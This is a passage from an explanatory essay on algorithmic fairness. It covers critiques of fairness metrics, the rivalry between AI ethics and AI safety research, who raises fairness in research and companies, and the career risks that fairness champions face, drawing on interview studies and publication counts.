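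The available categories may also fit badly. Curators told Zhao and colleagues that medical data often recorded only two genders, and that American ideas about race did not transfer to a South Asian country. Some had no practical alternative and used categories they considered inadequate.

Collecting more data can itself harm people. *Rethinking Fairness* (Weinberg, 2022), a survey of critiques of the field, describes projects that used pictures of immigrants, abused children and people under arrest to make facial recognition work better across groups. Researchers who fill a gap in their data without people's consent may treat them less fairly than the original product did.

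### Fairness as a social question

Weinberg's survey also contains a more basic objection, that equalising a metric may leave the real injustice untouched. Some pretrial tools, for example, let officials choose only between release, bail and detention, so even a perfectly balanced model would not offer defendants help getting to court. Facial recognition that works equally well on everyone can help a government justify more surveillance. For Weinberg, deciding whether to build a system at all should come before choosing a fairness metric.

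*Fairness Across Fields* (Valença and de Souza Santos, 2026) compared 45 literature reviews from software engineering with 25 papers from the humanities and social sciences. All 45 reviews defined fairness as an absence of discrimination in how a system distributes results, and 19 treated it as a formal property of the software. The humanities and social science papers emphasized history, structural inequality and power more. Some of this contrast comes from how the study selected those papers, because it searched specifically for work on the social effects of algorithms and critiques of engineers' approaches. Still, the contrast fits what Zhao and colleagues heard from some curators, who doubted that anyone could measure fairness at all.

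An engineer could conclude from this that fairness is someone else's job. The Belgian professor took a more moderate view and would leave only the political questions to others. The critics draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same premise. They want affected people to help decide what a system is for and developers to consider abandoning some systems. That would take more time and authority than calculating a metric.

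Unfair property taxes can have both social and technical causes. In 1966, after Black residents of Edwards, Mississippi, organised boycotts and pickets, the local assessor raised assessments on Black-owned homes ten times as much as on white-owned homes. A better model would not have stopped an official who wanted to punish protesters. But Smith and colleagues attribute most of today's unfairness in property taxes to poor data and models, which technical work can improve.

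Measurements can also start a political debate that might not otherwise happen. ProPublica's figures on COMPAS gave the tool's critics and defenders something specific to argue about, though they did not settle what courts owe defendants. The argument against spending time on a fairness metric is strongest when the metric would make a harmful system look acceptable, but that is also an argument against launching the system.

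### Competition with AI safety

Other researchers accept that fairness matters but think severe risks from advanced AI, such as a loss of human control over AI systems, matter more. AI safety research tries to prevent these harms. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the field to thinkers such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued that superintelligent AI could be so beneficial or so catastrophic that people must prepare for it. On this view, even a modest reduction in the chance of human extinction could matter more than making a lending model much fairer, partly because a catastrophe would also kill the people whom current models serve badly.

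Roytburg and Miller describe a second complaint about AI ethics, the field that includes most fairness research. This complaint, which they call the scoping argument, is that the field's recommendations, such as calls for justice or inclusion, can be hard to turn into changes to a model.

Critics of AI safety make the distraction argument, which says that focusing on unlikely future disasters takes money, talent and attention away from harms that are already happening, often to marginalised people. In the critics' view, those people then have to wait for fair treatment until researchers have dealt with risks that may never occur. Critics and supporters of AI safety disagree about how likely the disasters are and whether a small chance of an enormous harm should outweigh a certain but smaller one.

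Safety and ethics research are about the same size by number of papers. Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, using keywords and then a language model to find relevant work. They classified 2,874 papers as purely about safety, 2,959 as purely about ethics and 609 as mixed. More people had written only on safety (9,634) than only on ethics (7,264). The sample included nearly 1,500 papers from FAccT and AIES, two conferences devoted largely to ethics, so safety is probably ahead at general machine-learning conferences.

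Researchers in different fields seldom work together. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same category, and a small number of authors accounted for most of the links between the fields. But the division is less clear than this, because 51% of these authors had mixed publication records.

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used a language model to classify how 3,555 papers, about half from each field, discussed the other field. They found that 95.4% did not engage with it in any depth. Only 32 papers rejected the other field's approach outright, and most of those were from ethics. The model's ratings at first agreed only moderately with the researchers' own. Agreement improved after the researchers read the model's explanations and changed some of their ratings, so the final figures are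 not fully independent of the model.

Most researchers on each side therefore ignore the other. This is poor evidence of a direct fight, but the two sides could still be competing for money. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe a struggle over attention and funding, but neither study measured funding, so neither can show whether a grant for AI safety would otherwise have gone to fairness, more capable models or something unrelated.

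Direct competition between safety and ethics looks less inevitable given that they together accounted for 6.3% of the papers Roytburg and Miller searched. Even a large increase in safety research could draw its effort from the other 93.7%. Some work also serves both purposes, such as better tests and methods for explaining why a model produced a result. In other cases the aims conflict. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite evidence that methods for reducing toxic language can bias a model against marginalised groups, which a safety team would miss if it never compared groups.

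The argument from severe risks also applies better to some decisions than to others. A foundation deciding between two research programmes, or an AI company dividing a fixed budget, may have to choose between safety and fairness. But when a bank skips a fairness test, the time saved usually goes to a product feature, not to research on catastrophic risks.

### Reasons that justify a low rank and reasons that only explain it

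Giving fairness low priority is justified if the reason for doing so would still hold after someone checked the results for each group. A small gap between groups can be a good reason, particularly since correcting a nearly fair model may make it worse. A measured loss of accuracy can be another, if it would leave more people without help they need. A researcher who proves theorems about optimisation may have no groups to compare, and a funder may have weighed fairness against AI safety and decided that safety needs the next grant more. People can dispute these judgments, but they rest on a comparison.

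Many of the other reasons explain why fairness work stalls but don't justify the delay. A team may do nothing because nobody has chosen a metric, even though its managers could choose one for that product. It may assume that fairness would reduce accuracy without having measured whether it does, or lack group labels because nobody budgeted for a volunteer sample. If the law rules out every way of measuring a gap between groups, the team has an excuse for not knowing the gap's size, but it still has no grounds for assuming the gap is small.

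Commercial reasons for giving fairness low priority are sometimes justified and sometimes not. One curator told Zhao and colleagues about clients who saw no need to care about the last 1% if "99% of my customer[s] will be fine". The client may be right if the product recommends films and the 1% get slightly duller suggestions. But if the product denies them loans they would have repaid, the group's small size explains the client's decision without justifying it.

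## Who raises fairness and how they do it

Even when a team has no good reason to ignore a gap between groups, someone has to point it out and keep asking for a fix. Two studies of research authors suggest that women do this work more than their share of the field would predict, although most of the people doing it are men. The evidence on race is weaker.

### Who writes about machine learning and society

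In September 2020, Tao and Varshney downloaded the records of every paper on arXiv, the website where most machine-learning researchers post their work. Authors had tagged 71,605 papers as machine learning, and had also tagged 1,077 of those (1.5%) as "computers and society". The second tag covers fairness, but also transparency and the use of AI against problems such as poverty and disease.

Of the papers' 103,094 authors, 99,460 had written nothing on society, 1,904 only on society and 1,730 both kinds of paper. Tao and Varshney estimated gender from first names, using software that returns the probability that a person is male. For race and ethnicity, they used two models, one trained on surnames from the US census and the other on full names from Florida's voter register. They averaged the probabilities across each group, so an author with a 70% chance of being male counted as 0.7 of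 a man and 0.3 of a woman.

| Estimated share of authors | No papers on society | Both kinds | Only papers on society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 20.9% | 22.3% | 27.4% |
| Black | 5.7% | 5.5% | 7.1% |
| Hispanic | 7.7% | 7.3% | 9.7% |
| Asian | 37.0% | 36.7% | 26.6% |
| White | 49.7% | 50.4% | 56.6% |

Tao and Varshney conclude that people from groups underrepresented in computer science are more likely to work on its social side. Their figures support this better for gender than for race. The four racial shares add up to 100%, so when the Asian share falls by ten points, the other three combined have to rise by ten. Among authors not classed as Asian, the Black share rises only from 9.0% to 9.7% and the Hispanic share from 12.2% to 13.2%. But the share of women rises within every racial category, for example from 17.8% to 26.1% among authors whose names the software classed as white.

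Authors who wrote both kinds of paper resemble those who never wrote about society, so most of the difference comes from people who wrote only about society. Some of them may be sociologists, lawyers or doctors who came to machine learning because of its effects on people, and whose fields have more women. Tao and Varshney did not separate authors by discipline, so their figures cannot measure how often women already in machine learning choose this subject.

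### A larger gap in language research

In *NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'*, Tint (2026) found a wider gap in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text and speech. Tint searched the field's main archive of papers for 15 keywords and took the 50 authors the search engine ranked highest for each. Women made up 34.7% of the 150 authors under "bias", "fairness" and "ethics", but 17.8% of the 600 under the other 12 keywords, which included "machine translation" and "speech recognition".

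Tint determined gender from the pronouns on authors' profiles and web pages, and failed for only one person. Methods based on names miss far more people. For *Voices of Her* (2023), Ding, Liu and colleagues tried to classify 78,066 AI researchers by first name and succeeded with about half, partly because Chinese names lose their gender markers in the Latin alphabet. Ambiguous names may also have distorted Tao and Varshney's averages. They counted a name with a 50% chance of being male as half a woman, which probably inflates the estimated share of women most in the groups with the most Asian names. Those groups had written other kinds of paper, so the true difference between them and authors who wrote only on society may be larger than the table shows.

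The search engine's ranking is a bigger problem for Tint's figures. It favours pages that use a keyword often and recently, so it doesn't necessarily find the most productive or influential researchers. No author appeared under two keywords, even though topics such as language models and word embeddings overlap.

Other estimates of women's share of the field are higher than 17.8%. Women made up 24% of the members of the field's main professional association in 2017, according to data Tint cites, and 27% of NLP researchers with at least 100 citations, according to Ding and colleagues. Compared with those figures, women's share of the fairness areas is 8 to 11 points higher than in the field as a whole, rather than 17. Women's share also varies widely by topic. They were 8% of the top authors for speech recognition but 40% for both question answering and bias.

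Researchers based in Asia made up 10% of authors in the fairness areas, compared with 26.5% in other areas. Tint points out that the fairness areas nevertheless covered more continents, since they included every researcher from Oceania and one of the two from Africa. But these were only four people, too few to outweigh the shortage of researchers from Asia.

One reason for the shortage may be that much of this research is about the United States. *A Survey of Race, Racism, and Anti-Racism in NLP* (Field, Blodgett and colleagues, 2021) found that most papers on race dealt with English, and that the US census was the most commonly cited source for racial categories. A researcher in Seoul would find little in this research to apply to Korean society.

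### Choice, welcome and exclusion

Some people probably choose to work on fairness because they have been treated unfairly themselves. They may recognise the same pattern in a system's results and want to change it. Tao and Varshney also cite research in which female computer science students were more interested than male students in what computing could do for fields such as education and healthcare.

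The subfield may also be more welcoming to women. New, interdisciplinary fields often have no established hierarchy. Tao and Varshney write that women entered AI in the 1980s and 1990s partly because they had fewer stereotypes to fight there than in other areas of computing. A student who sees women leading fairness research may find it easier to imagine a career there, and may in time become a role model too. Ding and colleagues found that 14.5% of female researchers' co-authors were women, compared with 9.6% for researchers in general. This is consistent with women tending to work with women, but we cannot tell from these figures who initiated the collaborations.

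Other explanations involve pressure or exclusion. Supervisors may prefer students who resemble them, which makes it harder for women to enter areas that men dominate. Field and colleagues cite accounts of non-white researchers in a neighbouring field, human-computer interaction, who changed their research to suit their supervisors' interests. In NLP, as few as seven languages have wide support in datasets and models. A student who wants to build a translation system for another language may first have to create the data, and colleagues may then see the project as work on diversity rather than on translation.

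Tint also suggests that money from large technology companies leads women to work on fairness, because these companies employ many leading women and sponsor papers that discuss possible harms. There is little evidence for this. Ding and colleagues found women concentrated in the ten organisations that employ the most AI researchers, but four of the ten are universities.

Neither Tao and Varshney nor Tint tested these explanations against one another. A study that followed doctoral students could do so by asking which topic they had wanted at the start. Students drawn to fairness would name it, while those excluded from other areas would name something else.

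Tint calls the pattern a failure if other areas have pushed marginalised researchers out and left them concentrated in one place, but also a success because fairness has become a subfield where a more diverse group of people does well. More support for fairness research would build on that success, but it would not help women get into speech recognition. In Tint's sample, more women worked outside the fairness areas (107) than in them (52), and 98 of the 150 fairness authors were men.

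### Insiders and outsiders

The people who raise fairness may often belong to the groups that systems serve badly. Tao and Varshney consider whether that membership helps them do the research. They draw on a 1972 essay by the sociologist Robert Merton, who examined the claim that members of a group (insiders) understand it in ways that others (outsiders) cannot.

The strong version of the claim is that insiders and outsiders will reach different findings even when they study the same problem, and the weaker version is that they will choose different problems. Merton did not accept either version as a reason to exclude anyone. Everybody belongs to several groups at once, by age, class, sex and occupation, so if only complete insiders could study a group, hardly anyone would qualify. Outsiders may also question things that insiders take for granted, and Merton thought research needed both.

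According to Tao and Varshney, a Black woman who studies fairness may be an insider to the experience of discrimination but an outsider in machine learning, where few researchers are Black women. Her experience may suggest good questions, but as an outsider she has a harder time persuading colleagues that the answers count as science. Sociologists call such disputes over what belongs in a field "boundary work." Tao and Varshney expected this one to end with machine learning either expanding to accept knowledge drawn from experience or expelling research on society.

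In June 2020, people discovered that a program for sharpening blurry photographs turned Black, Hispanic and Asian faces into white-looking ones. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, said this happened because the program had learned from pictures of mostly white people. Timnit Gebru, who then co-led Google's ethical AI team, replied that harm from machine learning could not be reduced to biased data, and urged him to listen to people from marginalised communities.

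Tao and Varshney interpret the argument between LeCun and Gebru as a clash between lived experience and a narrower idea of science. But LeCun was explaining a fault in one program and Gebru was talking about harm in general, so both could have been right. Gebru also pointed him to a tutorial she had given with a colleague and to other scholars' research, so she was not relying on experience alone.

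Research on offensive language offers a better test. Field and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged tweets written in African American English. Participants were less likely to call a tweet offensive when told its likely dialect. Outsiders could therefore correct some of their mistakes with the right information, which is evidence against the strong version of the insider claim. The weaker version is still plausible, because somebody first had to suspect that dialect was affecting the labels.

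### How champions win over a product team

It is less clear who raises fairness inside companies. About half of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed were white and 60% were men, but the researchers had picked them for variety, so the figures don't show who does the work. Many interviewees said people from marginalised groups felt more of the pressure. Ayesha (a pseudonym), a Black woman who had worked at several technology companies, said the work "hits differently" for people who have experienced discrimination, and that she often felt she had to speak up.

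In their 2026 review, Deng and colleagues found that early studies typically describe individual advocates, some of whom noticed a bias by chance or started testing for bias after a casual conversation. More recent studies also describe engineers, designers and policy analysts whose job is responsible AI. Both groups still depend heavily on persuasion.

Champions often start by looking for allies. Dave, who worked in trust and safety, would find out who had the most influence on a team, then ask its manager and an engineer who knew the team which people needed to hear his results. Ayesha had to judge how often she could message engineers without losing their goodwill. Some champions focused on teams that cared and gave up on those that were indifferent or annoyed. That is a sensible use of limited time, but it means the uninterested teams get the least scrutiny.

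Many champions also choose their words carefully. Kate, a doctoral student who had worked at several companies, picked up each team's jargon and rarely said "fairness" or "ethics", which she considered loaded terms. She told teams she was there to help them make a better product, a goal everyone could support.

This argument works well when a fault affects many customers or embarrasses the company. It is weaker for small groups, such as the 1% of users in the earlier example, because a team could ignore them and still raise its headline metric. If "better product" means a higher overall score, the champion has accepted the measure that hides the problem. Avoiding the word "fairness" also carries a risk, because a team that fixes the fault without discussing the gap between groups may not look for such a gap next time.

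### Translating between roles

Champions also help colleagues understand one another. For *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness* (2023), Deng, Yildirim and colleagues interviewed 17 practitioners and held five workshops. In all, 23 people from 17 companies took part, including data scientists, designers and product managers. All had worked on fairness with people in other roles.

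Engineers and designers often evaluate a product differently. An engineer might compare error rates across groups, while a designer asks which users find the results insulting or useless. Each may think the other has overlooked what matters. One product manager turned some of the team's regular progress meetings into joint evaluations, where people reviewed the model's false positives and false negatives and discussed what each would mean for a user. The product staff then set a fairness requirement for every step, and the engineers wrote guidelines for meeting it.

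Other participants made fairness documents easier for colleagues to understand. A data scientist in healthcare worked with user researchers on a glossary that explained fairness metrics through real situations. A product manager at a firm with more than 25,000 employees added examples from the team's own product, a text sentiment detector, to the company's fairness guidelines. Designers ran workshops with cards that prompted people to ask how a product might treat someone unfairly, and some participants organised hackathons because engineers already enjoyed them.

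Some champions attached fairness to a process their company already enforced, which Deng and colleagues (2023) call piggybacking. One data scientist had written a fairness checklist, which the company rejected several times. A teammate then suggested adding the questions to the privacy assessment that every product had to complete before launch. Nobody had to persuade teams to fill in a new form, and people elsewhere in the company began asking how they could work on fairness.

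The tactic depends on a company already having a process that fairness can be added to. Everyone who described using privacy procedures this way worked at a very large company, and smaller firms may not have them. The data scientist also doubted that the arrangement would last, and wanted senior managers to give fairness its own resources.

Champions also relied on engineers' respect for numbers. One product manager scored each model feature from 1 to 10 and gave low scores to features without a fairness analysis, because engineers "just don't like low scores". Several participants who used such figures thought the numbers left out much of what fairness means. A team can raise its score by producing an analysis without changing how the product treats anyone.

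Nearly all the evidence for these tactics comes from the people who use them. They may remember mostly the meetings that went well, or credit their own persuasion for a change that a manager had already decided to make. Neither Ali and colleagues nor the 2023 study compared teams with a champion to similar teams without one.

### The colleagues they have to persuade

Researchers have rarely observed the people who are asked to adopt responsible AI (RAI) practices. In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied non-champions, people with no formal RAI role and no prior motivation to take one on, at one technology organisation that was introducing RAI processes. Between April and November 2023 they sat in on 15 meetings and working sessions, and they also interviewed staff.

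The organisation's governance team had written templates and training materials, coached data scientists and checked on their progress. Yet fairness came up only once in the project meetings, in passing. One data scientist filled in a design template but skipped the sections on fairness and validation because she needed only the part about data sources. Another team completed its templates after finishing the work, to show clients that it had complied.

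When Nahar and colleagues asked one data scientist about possible concerns, the data scientist immediately said the project had none. They suspect that news coverage has taught people to associate unfairness with race and gender, so people see no risk in a project that uses neither. They give an invented example of software that schedules lift repairs by how heavily each lift is used. A team could build it without handling any data about disability, yet it would delay repairs to a rarely used accessibility lift that might be the only way into the office for an employee with a disability.

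These observations come from a single organisation that did not allow recordings, and the researchers may have missed informal conversations about fairness. But the observations help explain why Ali and colleagues' interviewees found most coworkers agreeable but still struggled to get changes made. People can sincerely support fairness while believing it has nothing to do with their own project. A champion who argues only that fairness matters will not change that belief. Nahar and colleagues then tested stories of harm tailored to each person's own system.

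### What communities outside the team supply

A team's only champion can look for help elsewhere. FAccT is a venue whose reviewers know the subject, and champions bring some of what it publishes into companies. An engineer at a small consulting firm kept getting questions from colleagues who had tried to read FAccT papers, so the engineer used spare time to write a short, plain-language introduction to fairness. It became standard training for new employees.

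Other communities focus on getting people into the field. Black in AI, which Gebru and the computer scientist Rediet Abebe founded in 2017, holds workshops alongside NeurIPS and mentors people applying to graduate school. Queer in AI organises workshops and social events at major conferences, and has helped applicants pay graduate admission fees. Neither requires its members to study fairness. A mentor who helps a student into robotics or speech recognition works against the concentration that Tint describes.

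Masakhane, a network of researchers working on African languages, supplies data, which fairness champions inside companies often lack. With the help of native speakers, its members have built translation systems and labelled datasets, including a dataset for recognising names of people and places in ten African languages. Few large conferences would have led to this work without Masakhane. According to figures that Field and colleagues cite, only 5 of 2,695 author affiliations at five major NLP conferences in 2018 were African, compared with 1,114 from North America.

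Communities can also put pressure on companies from outside, though they may not control how the companies respond. The Algorithmic Justice League, founded by the researcher Joy Buolamwini, campaigns against harmful uses of AI. Buolamwini's research with Gebru and others showed that commercial face-analysis systems worked worse on people with darker skin. Partly in response to such findings, IBM researchers released a more diverse dataset of a million faces in 2019, meant to make the technology fairer. They took the pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr without the explicit consent of the people who posted them, and some of those people sued.

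### Whether a separate community isolates the subject

A strong specialist community could make it easier for everyone else to ignore fairness. A reviewer at a general conference might tell authors to send their paper to FAccT, and a researcher might assume that specialists will find any problems.

Field and colleagues found that NLP had "siloed" race as a niche topic. They searched the field's archive for papers that mentioned race or racism and found 165. Many barely discussed it, and 30 raised race only as background, motivation or an idea for future work. Of the 79 that remained, 21 were about abusive language and 20 about social science or social media, while only four were about core tasks such as parsing sentences. None were about machine translation, although an earlier survey had found eight papers on other kinds of bias in that area.

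This shows that researchers confined the subject to a few topics, but not that they did so because of a specialist community. The count stops in 2020 and leaves out papers published elsewhere, so it would miss a study of race and translation published at FAccT. Translation researchers may have neglected race because specialists had taken it up, or because they had never thought of it.

Tao and Varshney's figures suggest that the researchers themselves are not so isolated. Of the 3,634 authors who had written about machine learning and society, 48% had also written other machine-learning papers. The share must be higher among authors with more than one paper, since an author with only one could not have written both kinds. But an author can publish on fairness and then write a paper on faster training that doesn't mention group differences.

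Mainstream conferences also seem to accept the technical part of fairness research more readily than the rest. NeurIPS and ICML publish fairness metrics and algorithms, which look like other machine-learning research. Work that draws on lived experience or questions whether a system should exist is harder to judge by the same standards, and Tao and Varshney expected general conferences to discount it. If so, both outcomes they predicted may be happening at once, with the technical part of fairness joining the mainstream and the social part staying with specialists.

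The most direct evidence that people leave fairness to others comes from companies. Some product teams told the people Ali and colleagues interviewed that the work was "somebody else's problem" and tried to hand them all of it, even when only the product team understood the model. A research scientist in the 2023 collaboration study described engineers walking out of meetings and leaving one person to turn the discussion into principles and practices.

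Specialists may give their colleagues an excuse to ignore fairness, but they did not create the neglect. Highly cited papers from 2008 and 2009 contained almost no discussion of possible harm, years before fairness had a dedicated workshop. Closing the specialist venues would remove the places where fairness research gets expert attention, and nothing in the earlier papers suggests that the mainstream would take it up.

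## What champions gain and what they risk

An engineer at a consulting firm wrote an introduction to fairness for colleagues. It became standard training, but it may not have counted towards a promotion. Researchers call this invisible work, meaning labour that a project depends on but that job descriptions, evaluations and author lists do not count.

### Work that performance reviews leave out

Most of the companies where Deng and colleagues (2023) found people working on fairness did not count that work in annual evaluations. Much of it was explaining fairness to others. One machine-learning engineer tried to keep teaching materials up to date with new research, which could mean several major revisions in a week. Managers usually overlooked this effort, and colleagues underestimated how often the work had to be repeated. For example, when a designer scheduled another fairness workshop,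 a data scientist asked whether they hadn't got the answer last time.

Suppose two equally productive engineers each work 40 hours a week, and one champions fairness, spending five of those hours on it. Over a working year of 46 weeks, she spends 230 hours on fairness, or almost six working weeks. A manager who looks only at finished features will conclude that she got an eighth less done than her colleague. The champion can avoid this by doing the fairness work in the evenings, but then she gives up free time.

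Ali and colleagues found that companies were likely to judge employees by their contribution to the headline metric, so promotions depended on meeting launch dates and raising that metric. An engineer who spends the last week before a launch comparing results across groups may miss the deadline that her performance review depends on. If she finds a gap and the team closes it, users have no reason to complain about it, and her manager may not realise that anything was wrong.

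The evidence that companies leave fairness out of evaluations comes from employees' accounts. Leaving it out may slow champions' promotions, but neither study compared their promotions with those of colleagues. Everyone in the 2023 study had done fairness work, so they may have been unusually aware of how little credit it brought.

Author lists similarly leave out a colleague who spent a month helping other groups check their datasets, because they name only the people who contributed to a particular paper. Field and colleagues also cite non-white researchers in human-computer interaction who describe the invisible labour of representing "diversity". A researcher who sits on every committee that wants a diverse membership, for example, has less time to write papers.

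### Whether fairness research pays less

Nobody appears to have measured whether fairness papers bring fewer citations, grants or jobs than comparable work. A good test would pair each fairness paper with a paper on another topic from the same conference and year, by authors at a similar career stage, and then track these outcomes for both groups.

There is some evidence against a general penalty for fairness work. Two people interviewed by Fahimi and colleagues wrote early fairness papers that were highly cited. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* won one of the two best-paper awards at ICML in 2018, and another fairness paper was a runner-up. Both papers were mathematical, and mainstream conferences accept that kind of fairness research most readily. The awards are therefore weak evidence about the prospects of researchers who do qualitative work, such as interviewing rejected loan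 applicants.

Dedicated funding exists too. *The Responsible AI Ecosystem* (Tollon and Vallor, 2025) describes a British programme that will spend £15.9 million between 2022 and 2028, mainly to bring the arts and humanities into responsible AI. That is about £2.7 million a year for a subject much wider than fairness. We don't know how many people applied, so we cannot tell whether applicants had a better chance of a grant than other AI researchers.

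Fairness researchers can also gain political influence. Margaret Mitchell (2024), a computer scientist who used to co-lead Google's Ethical AI team, testified about AI to members of the US Senate Judiciary Committee. She told them that she had started her career in machine learning and language generation and had moved towards the technology's effects on people.

Companies have created more specialist jobs in responsible AI since 2023, but these jobs may not last. Donig found in *The Structural Failures Thwarting Responsible AI Development* that positions focused on ethics, such as AI ethicist and algorithmic auditor, fell from 58% of responsible-technology jobs in 2021 to 8% in 2025, while jobs in compliance and technical implementation came to dominate. Donig concludes that the field has largely evaporated, but the percentages alone do not show this. The share would have fallen just as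 far if the number of ethics jobs had stayed the same while the total number of responsible-technology jobs grew slightly more than sevenfold. Some compliance staff may also do fairness work under another title.

Others share Donig's pessimism. Causey (2025), in *Responsible AI is dying. Long live responsible AI*, argues that the field is in trouble, though he presents this as his own perception. Deng and colleagues' 2026 review cites studies where responsible-AI design and policy roles were fragile and lacked job security. A student who specialises in fairness may therefore find a job more easily than a decade ago but be less confident that it will still exist in five years.

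Credit may also depend on who does the research. Field and colleagues quote Rankin and Thomas, who wrote in 2019 that people see Black women's research on race, gender and class as "doing service". They argued that white colleagues who do the same research get attention for doing cutting-edge work. Rankin and Thomas were writing about human-computer interaction, and their argument does not measure how reviewers or hiring committees behave. If it also applies to machine learning, citation totals for the whole subject would hide the problem, because white researchers' citations would raise the total.

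### Evidence from other sciences

Larger studies of science in general have tested whether their choice of topic puts researchers at a disadvantage. In *Topic choice contributes to the lower rate of NIH awards to African-American/black scientists* (2019), Hoppe and colleagues examined applications for the standard research grant of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research. Between 2011 and 2015, Black applicants won these grants less often than white applicants and more often proposed research on communities and populations. Such research had lower award rates than research on basic biological mechanisms. After they controlled for other factors, including applicants' past achievements, topic choice accounted for just over 20% of the gap between Black and white applicants.

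When Lauer and colleagues re-analysed the applications in 2021, they found that reviewers had rated the topics Black applicants preferred about as well as others. Applications on those topics were funded less often mainly because they went to NIH institutes that funded a smaller share of what they received. Work on a topic can therefore be less likely to win funding because of how an agency divides its budget, even if reviewers treat it fairly.

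A penalty of this kind in machine learning would affect women more, since they are more likely than men to write about fairness. Suppose a funder accepts 15% of fairness proposals and 20% of all others, regardless of the applicant's gender. If 40% of women's proposals and 20% of men's are about fairness, women will succeed 18% of the time and men 19%. A much larger gap would probably have other causes as well.

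In *The Diversity–Innovation Paradox in Science* (2020), Hofstra and colleagues followed about 1.2 million people who earned US doctorates between 1977 and 2015 and used text analysis to find theses that connected concepts for the first time. Students from underrepresented groups made more of these new connections, but other scholars took them up less often. Even when their ideas were equally influential, these students were less likely to go on to successful academic careers.

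Neither study is about fairness research. One looked at a single funder in another field, the NIH, and Hofstra and colleagues covered all disciplines together. They make a penalty in machine learning more plausible but give no basis for estimating its size.

### The person who delivers the bad news

Champions can lose more than credit. Ali and colleagues describe an "individualization of risk", in which a company leaves individual employees to take on a problem it has no process for handling. If no rule requires a fairness test before launch, the person who noticed the gap usually has to decide whether to object. Speaking up may annoy people who influence her next promotion, but if she says nothing and the product harms someone, she will have known that the test was missing.

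Dave, the trust-and-safety worker, had started the work on AI ethics at an earlier employer. He left because he realised that if a serious problem appeared around a launch, he would have to act as a whistle-blower with nothing to protect him. He said the people expected to tell a team to cancel a product were often too junior to make that decision. Sam, who moved from a large technology company to a non-profit, also found it risky to argue loudly for slowing down. The company's process had no place for such objections, so she had to appeal to its leaders.

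When a fairness champion says no, colleagues can treat it as a personal opinion and blame her for the delay. A company lawyer faces much less of this risk because everyone knows that saying no is part of a lawyer's job.

Many of Ali and colleagues' interviewees thought people from marginalised groups were more likely to speak up and at greater risk when they did. Ayesha said some of the reactions she got reminded her of white supremacist threads on Reddit. She had to stay diplomatic rather than shut these conversations down. In the 2023 collaboration study, a machine-learning engineer who was a woman of colour felt uncomfortable lecturing colleagues on why fairness should come first.

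These accounts are good evidence of what the work felt like, but they don't establish that companies punished women or people of colour more often than others for raising the same problem. That would require records of who objected and what happened to them afterwards. Dave, a white man, felt enough pressure to leave, so the risk is not confined to marginalised groups.

The fear itself is easier to document. Four of the 25 interviewees refused to be recorded because the subject was sensitive and they saw a risk to their position. Others, especially those still working in the industry, worried that readers might identify them from quotations. An employee who believes speaking up will damage her career may stay quiet even if her manager would welcome the warning.

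### What engineers can do about a concern

The risks of objecting are not specific to fairness. *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 115 people who build software and interviewed 21 of them about any ethical concern they had had at work. The most common concerns were military uses (17 people) and privacy (14). Only three people mentioned worsening inequality, so the study is better evidence of how employers respond to objections in general than of how they respond to objections about fairness.

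The engineers' experiences show that an employer's response to a concern depends heavily on its own interests. One interviewee found what looked like a safety problem in a simulation of construction cranes. Several serious crane accidents had made the company anxious, so it investigated at once and found a data-entry error. On another project, the same engineer had to write software that rounded the coordinates of properties when checking whether they qualified for insurance. He feared that rounding would put some homes on the wrong side of a boundary and deny their owners cover, so he suggested adding a third answer, "maybe", so that somebody would check the homes near the boundary. The client told him she did not care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he quit.

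Both were technical problems that an engineer could explain clearly. The first threatened the company's own reputation, while the second mainly threatened homeowners who had no say in the project. Many fairness problems resemble the second, because the people a product serves badly may not be the customers who pay for it.

Other engineers tried different approaches, with mixed results.

| Approach | What the engineer did | What happened |
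|---|---|---|
| Propose a fix | Suggested tracking employees' locations only while they were on site | The manager shared the privacy concern but said the fix was too much work |
| Appeal to the company's interests | Argued that the team lacked the staff for facial identification and should only verify whether two pictures showed the same person | The project changed direction |
| Give an ultimatum | Refused to help rush out an update to hospital software | Managers reconsidered whether they needed it |
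| Ask for another project | Stopped contributing to the work that caused concern | The original project survived |
| Resign | Left after the manager rejected the location-tracking fix | The client cancelled the project |

The engineer who made the successful appeal about facial identification was worried about bias and surveillance, but he won the argument by talking about staffing, much as some fairness champions talk about "a better product". If the company had hired more people, his stated reason for avoiding the riskier system would no longer have applied.

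Resigning can stop a project that depends on one person's skills, but the company often replaces that person. One respondent who turned down a contract later heard that the company had hired someone else, and wondered whether it would have been better to take the job and do it badly.

Whether people felt able to object also depended on their finances. Respondents without debts or dependants found it easier, while others said they needed the job to support a family. One interviewee could afford to leave because he had received life insurance money after his father's death. Another explained that Indian engineers on H-1B visas need a job to stay in the United States and may have only a short time to find a new one if they lose theirs.

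Even a friendly workplace could make it socially harder to object, and a company's invitation to raise concerns does not remove that difficulty. Some respondents hesitated because they liked their boss, and one interviewee found it easier to challenge his manager while working remotely because they were less close.

Widder and colleagues' respondents had been coding for 17 years on average, and 80 of the 115 were men, so most were probably in a stronger position than a junior employee from a marginalised group. Because they had volunteered to talk about ethical concerns, the study cannot show how common such concerns are.

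A larger survey suggests that regret is widespread. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports on a study by researchers in Oslo, based on a 2024 survey of 421 developers. More than half had felt regret about the social impact of a project at their current company, yet most said they would ignore the problem if their work put them in a compromising position. That could reflect fear, indifference or a belief that objecting would achieve nothing. The developers were also predicting their own behavior, and people can overestimate or underestimate their courage.

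### Exhaustion, and how much of it comes from the work

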